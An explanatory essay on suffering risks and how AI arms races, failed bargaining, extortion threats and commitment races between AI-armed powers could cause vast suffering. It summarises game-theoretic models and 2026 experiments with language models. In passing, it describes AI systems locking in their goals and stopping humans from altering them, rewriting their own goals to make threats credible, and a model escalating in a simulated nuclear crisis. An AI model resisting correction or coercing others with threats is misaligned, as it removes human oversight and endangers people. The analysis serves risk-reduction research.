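# International cooperation and the prevention of AI arms races as ways to reduce suffering risks

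## What are suffering risks, and why would rivalry over AI affect them?

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible future events that would cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Most researchers who study them expect that such an event would require advanced technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) worries them most. One proposal for lowering the risk is for states and companies to cooperate over advanced AI instead of racing to build it, and for the powers that end up with it to avoid destructive conflict. The idea goes back at least to 2013. It depends on claims about how rivals behave, on which history and game theory offer some guidance, and also on claims about the far future, for which there is very little evidence.

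### What counts as an s-risk

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines suffering risks (s-risks) as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", a definition later writers quote. By "significant", Althaus and Gloor mean significant relative to all the expected future suffering that people today could do something about.

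Other authors define s-risks by comparison with present or past suffering. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires an amount several orders of magnitude above current suffering. He therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come true, although farms were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. The choice of measure matters little to the argument about AI, but the two can give different answers. If the future holds enormous suffering anyway, an event could cause far more suffering than has occurred in Earth's history and still be small by Althaus and Gloor's measure.

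The difference between s-risks and existential risks matters more. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this puts extinction in the same class as futures full of misery. They imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. With only one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, humanity has kept nearly all its potential, so the event is not an existential catastrophe. Yet it has about a million billion times as many victims as there are people alive today.

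Preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future, but doesn't necessarily make that future better. Some measures plausibly do both, and Althaus and Gloor mention greater global stability as an example. Readers can accept the definition of s-risks without taking a side in the separate moral dispute over whether they deserve priority over extinction.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

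- **Incidental** s-risks are side effects. An AI system might run huge numbers of simulations to predict what people or other systems will do, in enough detail that the simulated minds suffer. Nobody wants the suffering, but nobody will pay to avoid it either.
- **Agential** s-risks involve harm on purpose. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to create the worst outcome it can in order to make the other side yield.
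- **Natural** s-risks need no agent at all. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals might be common on many planets.

Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying because astronomers have found no life elsewhere. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the result as an incidental s-risk. Rivalry between states has no obvious bearing on natural s-risks, but it does affect agential ones, because conflict provides the motive for deliberate harm. It affects incidental s-risks less directly. Avoiding a side effect takes time or money, and a competitor who fears falling behind has less of both to spare.

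### Why advanced AI matters

People have done terrible things without AI, but DiGiovanni's first reason for singling it out is scale. Software can be copied, so AI labour can grow far faster than a human workforce, and a system with general abilities might eventually direct more resources than any civilisation on Earth.

He then argues that an agent pursuing a final goal has a reason to keep that goal from changing, because it judges every proposed change by the goal it has now. If one system defeats its competitors and stops humans from altering it, the goals it has at that moment may persist for a very long time, an outcome known as lock-in. This is one reason a race lasting a few years could matter so much. The conditions under which developers finish the first such system, including how hurried and hostile they are, might shape everything after it.

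The claim that digital minds could suffer is the most contested part of the case. Some theories of consciousness allow it, and if they are right, the number of possible victims has no biological limit. DiGiovanni calls the claim philosophically controversial. If it is false, the simulated minds in Baumann's example feel nothing and the incidental category is much smaller, though humans and animals could still suffer on a large scale.

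*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) brought these worries into a debate about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that had often treated human extinction as the main danger. The field is still small and its scenarios are speculative. Baumann calls his own examples "informed guesses" and adds that scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct empirical evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reasons to want something other than more suffering. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, likewise notes that there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes.

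Althaus and Gloor reply that although each scenario may be improbable, there are many of them, so the chance that at least one occurs may be fairly high. If ten independent scenarios each have a probability of one per cent, the chance of at least one is nearly ten per cent. But the one per cent is a guess, and if each probability were one in a million, the total would be about one in a hundred thousand. Althaus and Gloor also admit in a note that many of the same processes could produce unintended pleasure. Nobody has a method for checking any of these probabilities, so a stated probability of an s-risk is best read as someone's judgement.

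### Baumann's risk factors

Researchers can make progress without relying on any single scenario by asking what would make many of them worse. Baumann tries this in *Risk factors for s-risks*, a 2019 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk. He takes the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention, where bad government adds to the damage by hampering the response, even though it does not cause the disaster.

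The most basic risk factor on Baumann's 2019 list is advanced technology, above all the ability to settle space, because without it the possible amount of suffering stays limited. The next is a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. People may be unaware of these risks, indifferent to the victims, or under so much competitive pressure that they skimp on safety. Baumann gives an arms race as an example of such pressure and warns that it could end in escalating conflict. The list also includes weak security against people who want to do harm, and polarisation between groups whose values have little in common.

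Later lists use somewhat different categories. Knutsson's (2025) summary of the literature, in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, lists conflict and malevolent actors separately, alongside technology, space settlement and lack of prevention. "Malevolent" here refers to personality traits such as sadism and psychopathy in people with power; Baumann's historical examples are Hitler and Stalin.

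Baumann also guesses that a world with all four of his factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in one respect can make up for failures in another. If few people care about suffering but the political system still produces fair compromises, those few can obtain protections for the victims that require little sacrifice from everyone else. Without such compromises, the same indifference does far more damage. Technology comes closest to literally multiplying the other factors, since groups that hate each other can do only limited harm if they lack the means. The direction of the effect is plausible, but Baumann offers no model or data to support its size.

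If he is roughly right, reducing rivalry over AI is an attractive goal because rivalry affects several factors at once. It can speed up the technology and penalise caution. It also increases hostility, and Baumann observes in his typology that extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, tribalism and the desire for revenge.

However, Baumann suspects that strong defences may be even more dangerous than strong weapons for s-risks, because nobody can deter a well-defended power from what it does inside its own territory. A stable peace between secure blocs would prevent war but might not help the beings inside a cruel bloc.

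### Tomasik's argument

Brian Tomasik, whom Althaus and Gloor credit with essentially coining the term "s-risk", had already argued against an AI arms race in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thinks governments would probably take over the development of general AI or become close partners in it, because militaries would not leave something so important to national security to private firms indefinitely. He allows for exceptions, such as a breakthrough so sudden that no government sees it coming.

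Hostility between those governments would then do harm in three ways. First, it encourages risk-taking, because a state that fears losing will cut safety work to improve its chances. Second, it worsens motives, because more hostile states are more inclined to treat AI as a weapon and less willing to build the other side's interests into the system. Tomasik gives the example of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He expects that in a cold war, Americans would balk at including the Chinese. Third, hostility makes errors of judgement more likely, including a failure to see the dangers at all. If so, reducing hostility should improve the odds of a good outcome.

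The essay is less about suffering than its later use might suggest. Tomasik mentions suffering only once, when he says there is room to "reduce suffering, if everyone takes things more slowly". The rest concerns bad outcomes in general, and Baumann's risk factors supply the connection between arms races and s-risks. The prediction about governments has not come true so far, because private companies have built the leading systems. This weakens the argument somewhat, but DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that developers in a race have an incentive to neglect safety measures that guard against improbable disasters and don't improve ordinary performance. Tomasik also thought that a race among a dozen private developers could easily be worse than one between governments, because coordination might be impossible.

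Bostrom had argued that rival teams would not share what they learn about controlling AI. Tomasik answers that they would not share what they learn about making it powerful either, which would slow everyone down. He does not know which effect is larger. He also worries that public talk of an arms race could start one, though on balance he thinks this danger is small, and he suspects that direct technical research on AI safety does more good per dollar than work for international cooperation.

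Two small organisations continue this line of thought. One is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that has shifted its focus from relations between governments towards relations between AI systems. Its *About us* page lists its current focus as harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. According to its *Research* page, most of its work in 2026 belongs to two programmes, one on the characters, or "personas", that language models take on, and one on changes to bargaining strategies that would leave every party better off. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) warns that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences.

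The Center for Reducing Suffering pays more attention to politics. It regards tribalism as a risk factor because tribalism exacerbates conflict, and it looks for reforms that would reduce polarisation, such as changes to voting systems. Knutsson, who is affiliated with the center, lists better international cooperation and avoiding AI arms races among the measures proposed in the literature.

### Three games

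Rivals may race even if racing is bad for them. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes three textbook games in which players may fail to cooperate even though everyone does better if everyone cooperates. Game theorists call such situations social dilemmas. Each of two players, A and B, either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. For AI, cooperating could mean holding back until a system is safe, and defecting could mean rushing ahead. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first, and higher is better.

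| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | 0, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Greed | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fear | 1 | 1 | −9 |

Clifton defines greed as what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear as what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. A social dilemma needs at least one of them to be above zero. (It also needs mutual cooperation to beat an even chance of exploiting and being exploited. Clifton's numbers for chicken give a tie on that point, which changes nothing here.)

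In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets one point more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both defect and end with −2 each when they could have had −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Scholars of international politics have long described arms races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which both states would prefer that both disarm, but neither wants to be the one without weapons. Getting both to cooperate requires changing the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty for cheating. More trust would not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

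The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Greed is negative in this game because a player who expects cooperation does better by cooperating too, so cooperation fails only through fear. If A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns A an average of 3*p* and defecting earns *p* + 1, so A should cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. Two players who both want the stag can still end up with hares if each thinks the other is only 40 per cent likely to cooperate.

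In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants to hold course if the other will swerve, but would much rather swerve than crash. The game has two stable outcomes, one in each player's favour, and nothing in the game determines which will occur. It also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each player holds course one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. The greater danger comes from commitment. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first, and if both do it at once they crash.

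People disagree about which of these games describes competition over AI, and the answer matters because each game calls for a different remedy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Like those who want the United States to race, they assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. But they conclude that a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. If the winner faces these dangers, winning is worth less than mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma. This holds only for a government that believes in the dangers. If a government is confident that it can control what it builds, it will still value winning above mutual restraint, and for that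 government the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

The tables include only the players' preferences, so a deal that suits both players could leave animals or digital minds suffering as before. Most real conflicts also don't fit in a table with four cells, as Clifton points out. Governments conceal their strength and watch one another during years of negotiation. Two governments can both prefer a settlement to war and still fight because neither believes the other's account of its strength or its promise to keep the terms.

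## How could conflict between powers armed with AI cause suffering on a vast scale?

Two powers that each run their economy and armed forces with advanced AI might dispute territory or the resources of space. They might be states, or AI systems that have come to act on their own behalf. Instead of fighting for what it wants, one of them might find it easier to threaten the other with something terrible, and it might carry out the threat if the other refuses to give way. The worst agential s-risks could arise when such threats are carried out, because the threatener chooses the outcome for how terrible it is.

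### Threats by parties that do not want suffering

A power can threaten mass suffering without being cruel. Governments with nuclear weapons have threatened for decades to kill millions of civilians, and presumably few of them wanted those deaths for their own sake. The threat is useful because the other side cares about the civilians. Similarly, a power that cares about suffering gives its rivals something to threaten it with. A rival that is indifferent to suffering might threaten to create huge numbers of digital minds in agony (if digital minds can suffer) because its opponent would concede a lot to prevent it.

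Clifton's 2020 research agenda counts extortion of this kind as a possible failure of cooperation, alongside war. Carrying out a threat usually wastes resources, because by then the demand has already failed. The threatener still spends resources on doing the harm and may face retaliation.

However, a threat works only if the target expects it to be carried out. A party that wants to use threats needs a reason to carry them out, such as a reputation to protect with later opponents, or it has to commit itself in advance. Threats can then be worth making even if they usually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the threatener gains 50 if the target yields and loses 5 if the target refuses and it carries out the threat. If the target yields only one time in five, the threatener carries out four of every five threats and still gains 6 on average (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5), in a calculation that leaves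 out the victims' suffering.

Targets can respond by refusing more often. With these numbers, threats stop being worthwhile once the target yields less than about one time in eleven. But the target has to convince the threatener of its firmness beforehand, and the two may disagree about how firm it is. The harm happens when they misjudge that firmness and reach an outcome that both would have made concessions to avoid. Political scientists have long studied an older version of this problem in asking why states go to war.

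### Why rational parties fight

War is destructive, so two states that could foresee its outcome would do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. He set aside explanations that rely on irrational leaders or on leaders who gain from wars while their people suffer.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 points. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 15 points from the fighting itself. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 points to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. Both would do better than war with any split that gives A more than 45 but less than 75 points. This bargaining range is 30 points wide, equal to their combined losses from fighting. Fearon shows that such a range exists under broad conditions, provided that the states can divide the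 stakes and don't enjoy gambling with them.

One reason they might fight anyway is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate or conceal them. Suppose B wrongly believes that it would win with probability 0.75. It then expects 60 from war and won't accept less, while A still insists on 45. Their demands add up to 105, which is more than there is to divide. A could tell B the truth, but a weak A would make the same claims, so B has little reason to believe it, and proving the claims might give away A's advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and Fearon cites a historian who suspects that the army's secrecy was partly to blame.

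AI could make such mistakes more common. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. He observes that AI capabilities are hard to measure, that people cannot see how the systems reach their decisions, and that such a war would have no precedent. Rival states would face much the same difficulties in judging each other's AI.

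Indivisible stakes, such as a throne, can also cause war in theory. Fearon found this explanation less compelling than his other two, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even if the prize cannot be divided, the states can draw lots for it with the same odds that a war would give them. A would then expect 60 instead of 45, and B 40 instead of 25. Clifton suggests a version in which both sides run a simulation of the war that they both trust and abide by the result. But the loser of the draw may fight anyway, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as one more case of the remaining explanation, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a deal.

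### When the balance of power is about to shift

This inability to make credible commitments may be the most worrying of Fearon's explanations when it comes to AI. Suppose A is about to finish a much more capable AI system, which will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.6 today to 0.95 tomorrow.

| | Today | Tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Value of war to A | 45 | 80 |
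| Value of war to B | 25 | −10 |
| Most that B can get from a peaceful split | 55 | 20 |

Tomorrow A will be able to get 80 by fighting, so B can hope for at most 20 from a settlement. Fighting today is worth 25 to B, so B attacks because it fears the terms A will be able to dictate tomorrow, not because it fears an attack. This happens even though both sides know the odds exactly and would prefer a permanent split of 60 to 40. A would promise that split today, but B has no reason to believe the promise, because tomorrow A will gain by breaking it.

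The example assumes that B keeps nothing of what A concedes today. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the prize yields benefits in every period, and A can hand over all of them until its power has grown. That may keep the peace if the change is slow, but not if it is large and quick. Size matters because B weighs the shift against the losses that peace would avoid. Here the shift is worth 35 points, and those losses are only 30. If A's chance rose only to 0.85, B could expect up to 30 tomorrow and would have no reason to attack. Powell derives a general condition of this form and finds the same mechanism in several kinds of war.

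Goldstein gives reasons to expect abrupt shifts from AI: new abilities can appear suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and systems might start improving themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

The argument is weaker for states that already have large nuclear arsenals. If each side would lose 60 points by fighting instead of 15, their combined losses would exceed the value of the prize, and no shift in the odds could make attacking worthwhile. For the argument to hold, A's new system would have to threaten B's ability to retaliate, or B would have to care about the stakes far more than about its losses.

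An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. A then needs at least 65 to accept peace and B needs at least 45, a total of 110. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason from this extreme case. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so aggravate other causes of war.

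More information does not always prevent or end a war. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and that this made war more likely because Britain wasn't willing to give him what he wanted. Fighters in civil wars usually understand each other's strength well after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five. Better intelligence about a rival's AI might therefore prevent some wars but not others.

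### Commitment races

Technology that lets parties bind themselves could help when conflict stems from their inability to do so, but it could also make threats more dangerous. Clifton expects AI systems, or the people who oversee them, to have the same incentive as the drivers in the game of chicken, and to commit early to carrying out a threat unless the other side meets their demands. A contest to commit first is called a commitment race.

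Human leaders can usually change their minds, which limits what they can commit to. Software might be able to make firmer commitments, because a developer or the system itself could alter the code that makes the decision. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might even change its own goals to threaten others more effectively and to resist blackmail. A system that has made itself want to punish refusals needs no further reason to carry out the punishment. This possibility complicates DiGiovanni's argument that an agent will protect its goals from change.

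The race is dangerous because it rewards parties for committing before they know what others have committed to. In the original example, A could get anything from 45 to 75 without war. A's designers might think it fair to divide the savings from peace equally, which gives A 60 and B 40, while B's might think it fair to divide the whole prize equally. Both sides would do better under either split than in a war. But if A has bound itself to fight for 60 and B has bound itself to fight for 50, their demands exceed the prize of 100, so they fight and end up with 45 and 25.

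Clifton notes that transparency can either reduce or increase the risk of conflict. A country that watches its rival closely is likely to notice it building a doomsday device, and can react before both sides have committed themselves. But transparency also gives countries more reason to make irreversible commitments, which are less useful for pressuring a rival that can't see them.

### Would aligned or superintelligent systems find a deal?

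Much technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers want. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that alignment does not remove the risk of bargaining failure. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, both governments would have seen all-out nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Two AI systems could likewise serve their own sides faithfully and still fail to reach an agreement.

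He thinks greater intelligence isn't enough either. Several agreements may be better than war, with each favouring a different side, and more intelligence doesn't reveal which is the right one. A system could avoid the problem by accepting any offer better than war, but others would exploit it. In the example, B would always end up with 25.

The other difficulty is prior beliefs, the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees any evidence. One system may consider its own threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and both may have reasoned well from their priors. Torges disagrees here with Fearon, who follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimates. Harsanyi's view implies that two systems that shared all their data would agree about who would win a war, but Torges thinks they might still disagree,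 because the evidence about how another agent will behave can fit several different models of it.

Torges finds some support in experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The average offer from Western university students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. People from different cultures also tend to cooperate less with each other than with people from their own. Torges treats this as weak evidence, because distrust of strangers alone could explain it.

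In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton takes seriously the objection that superintelligent systems would see the danger and avoid it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better.) Such systems might let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In theory, if both parties can commit to a deal and can reveal their secrets on condition that the other side accepts it, an efficient outcome is always available to them.

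The first powerful AI systems might learn how to start a destructive war before they learn how to make themselves transparent, or they might fear that a rival will overtake them while they work on transparency. For very complex systems, the relevant facts may be too difficult to verify. Clifton also warns that partial progress could backfire, because making commitments slightly more credible might encourage more threats. Even with perfect transparency, parties would still have to make some commitments while uncertain about what others have committed to.

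Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has proposed a way for agents with different standards of fairness to deal with one another. Each agent accepts a demand it considers unfair just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose again that A demands 60 and B thinks A deserves only 50. Since A can get 45 from war, B would accept less than a third of the time, which leaves A better off asking for 50. But if A sincerely thinks 60 is fair and won't take less, they will fight more than two-thirds of the time.

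Torges accepts that many advanced systems might be "reasonable" enough to work out a shared rule together. He claims only that training is not guaranteed to produce such systems, and that choosing the rule is itself a bargaining problem, because each rule favours someone. This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how often such systems would fight. The obstacles Clifton describes apply mostly to an early period of rivalry, so there is more reason to worry about that period than to expect perpetual war between mature superintelligences.

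### Revenge, fanaticism and cruel leaders

In the examples so far, neither side wanted anyone to suffer. Baumann observed that long and bitter conflicts can change this. Hatred also makes bargaining harder. If each side in the first example comes to value a point lost by its enemy half as much as a point gained for itself, A needs at least 55 points to prefer peace and B needs at least 35, so the bargaining range shrinks from 30 points to 10. If each side values the enemy's loss as much as its own gain, the only split both would accept is 60 points for A and 40 for B.

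Clifton thinks it very unlikely that an agent would be purely spiteful, caring only about making another worse off, or so unforgiving that it would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Milder forms of these traits are easier to imagine, and AI systems might learn them in training. For example, if developers select whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent gains by giving up one point to make an opponent lose two.

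Fanatics resemble Clifton's unforgiving agent. They are certain of their cause, see their opponents as evil and think almost anything is permissible, so they reject compromises that less certain people would accept. Rivalry between great powers can encourage this way of thinking. During the Cold War, soldiers and militias in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and a million people in the anti-communist purge of 1965–66, with encouragement from the United States.

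Motives also affect what happens after a war. Someone who uses suffering as leverage has no reason to continue once the other side surrenders, but someone who believes that the enemy deserves to suffer may continue after winning. Advanced technology might let the punishment last far longer than a human lifetime. The customs that protect prisoners may not help much. Goldstein argues that limits on war depend on points of similarity that each side expects the other to respect. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

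Malevolent leaders also weaken the argument that rivals can reach a peaceful bargain. Fearon's bargaining range is guaranteed only if leaders dislike gambling with what they have, and he names Hitler as a possible exception. Dictators may also escape most of the harm from wars they start. Alignment in Torges's sense would not protect against such leaders, because an AI that faithfully carried out a sadist's orders would count as aligned. These points don't settle how often such people would gain control of advanced AI, or whether they could then keep power permanently.

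### Experiments with language models

Recent experiments test small parts of this theory. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bargaining game in which two players divide items without talking and can lose points over items that both claim. Among the players were two open models from OpenAI, and the larger, GPT-oss-120B, earned more and coordinated better than GPT-oss-20B. Its partners did well too. But having the models reason for longer improved neither their own scores nor the joint result. The advantage of the larger model slightly favours the optimists, although both players in this game know and accept the scoring rule.

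Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate deals with several terms. The researchers told some models what the other side wanted. These models understood the information early and accurately, but it did not reliably get them better deals, so removing private information was evidently not enough for them to bargain well. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Requiring models to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

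Binding contracts have not solved the problem either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests models that trade several resources and can negotiate contracts, written in anything from formal notation to ordinary language. Models of various sizes did poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions. This result is relevant because rival powers are seldom equal, but the models may have lacked a skill that later ones will acquire.

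*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 15,000 negotiations in which each of five leading models played both buyer and seller against every model. The paper attributes failures in negotiation to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Agreeable models seem unlikely to make the rigid commitments that Torges worries about. But the paper also develops a method for training models to negotiate, and companies that want their agents to win may train the agreeableness out of them.

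*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers another 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. Some pair leading models from different companies, a situation in which Torges would expect incompatible habits to cause trouble. But a failed supply contract does little harm, and neither side can threaten the other with anything worse. Large totals can also make the amount of evidence seem greater than it is. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports 1,644 model calls across four studies but bases its inferences on pairs of games, and its comparison of bargaining rules used only 18 games.

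*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports sophisticated reasoning by leading models in simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, the model has 20 turns to deal with an opponent trying to overthrow its government. The model is told that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may only be playing its assigned role. Its choice would be a good reason to keep it away from real weapons, but would reveal little about whether a far more capable system with its own interests would create suffering to get its way.

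## Why do states and companies race, and what does racing do to caution?

Competition over AI can do harm long before finished systems come into conflict, because companies and states have a reason to spend less time on precautions while building them. A developer that spends six more months on safety gives its rivals six months to catch up. If a rival then finishes first with a less careful design, the extra work may protect nobody.

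### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

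A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, or *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The two options are equally good when

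*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses a safety level above *D*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, the runner-up does better by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore have the leader settle at *D*/*e*, or at complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. Once enmity is 0.3 or lower, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

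The runner-up never wins in this example, but its willingness to cut corners is enough to make the leader cut them too. A company can therefore cut corners even if it sincerely prefers caution. Doubling the lead would help as much as halving the enmity, and people sometimes defend export controls on chips on the grounds that a larger lead leaves more room for caution.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand how large the lead will be. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and calculate the average risk. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2, where the difference between the most and least capable possible teams counts twice as much as the difference between complete safety and none.

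| Chance of disaster if each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability and a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from its own recklessness. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

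More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that everyone would be safest if no team knew how capable any team was, including itself. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows that it could take the lead by sacrificing a little safety. Without that information, it can't tell whether the sacrifice would change anything.

That conclusion depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms race if the risk is low enough and hold back out of self-interest if it is high enough. At risk levels in between, both racing and restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

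Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 4 per cent a year when both go at full speed, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing down to keep pace with safety research would cut their profit growth to 2 per cent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, the firms are better off holding back together only when that risk exceeds 2 per cent a year. This assumes that they care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

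Information helps in this second model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. The two findings are compatible because knowing a rival's position is more useful to parties that can respond to each other. AI companies release new models every few months and can adjust their plans, so the second model seems closer to their situation. The first may fit a final sprint in which nobody expects another chance to respond.

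### The missing distinction between disasters

The 2013 model assigns every disaster a value of zero, so human extinction counts the same as a future full of suffering. For anyone concerned with s-risks, this is the model's most important omission. It also assigns every success a value of 1, even if the winner's AI does exactly what its owners want and they don't care about animals or digital minds.

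The fall from 70 to 40 per cent in the example is therefore a fall in disasters of every kind. If one disaster in a hundred involves vast suffering, the chance of vast suffering falls from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent. But more careful projects might fail in different ways from reckless ones. If two in a hundred of their disasters involved vast suffering, the chance would be 0.8 per cent, slightly higher than the original 0.7. Nobody knows the real shares. The model gives good reason to think that hostility makes accidents more likely, but showing that it also makes s-risks more likely needs a separate argument.

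### Precautions against rare outcomes

One such argument starts from the fact that developers don't reduce all their precautions equally. Suppose two tests each take a week. The first prevents a failure that would ruin the company and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The second prevents an outcome that is 10,000 times worse and has a one in 10,000 chance. Measured by expected harm, the second test is worth ten times as much as the first. But a company can only be ruined once, and if it counts both outcomes simply as ruin, the first test looks a thousand times as valuable as the second.

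A developer without competitors might rank the two tests in the same order, but it could take two weeks and run both. A developer in a race has to choose, and will drop the second. DiGiovanni described this incentive when he wrote that racing companies neglect improbable disasters. Companies won't learn from experience that skipping the test is a mistake, because those that skip it will almost certainly see nothing go wrong, and the one company that runs it will look slow.

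Governments may be no better at protecting such precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable. Officials who thought this way would give little weight to a risk of one in 10,000.

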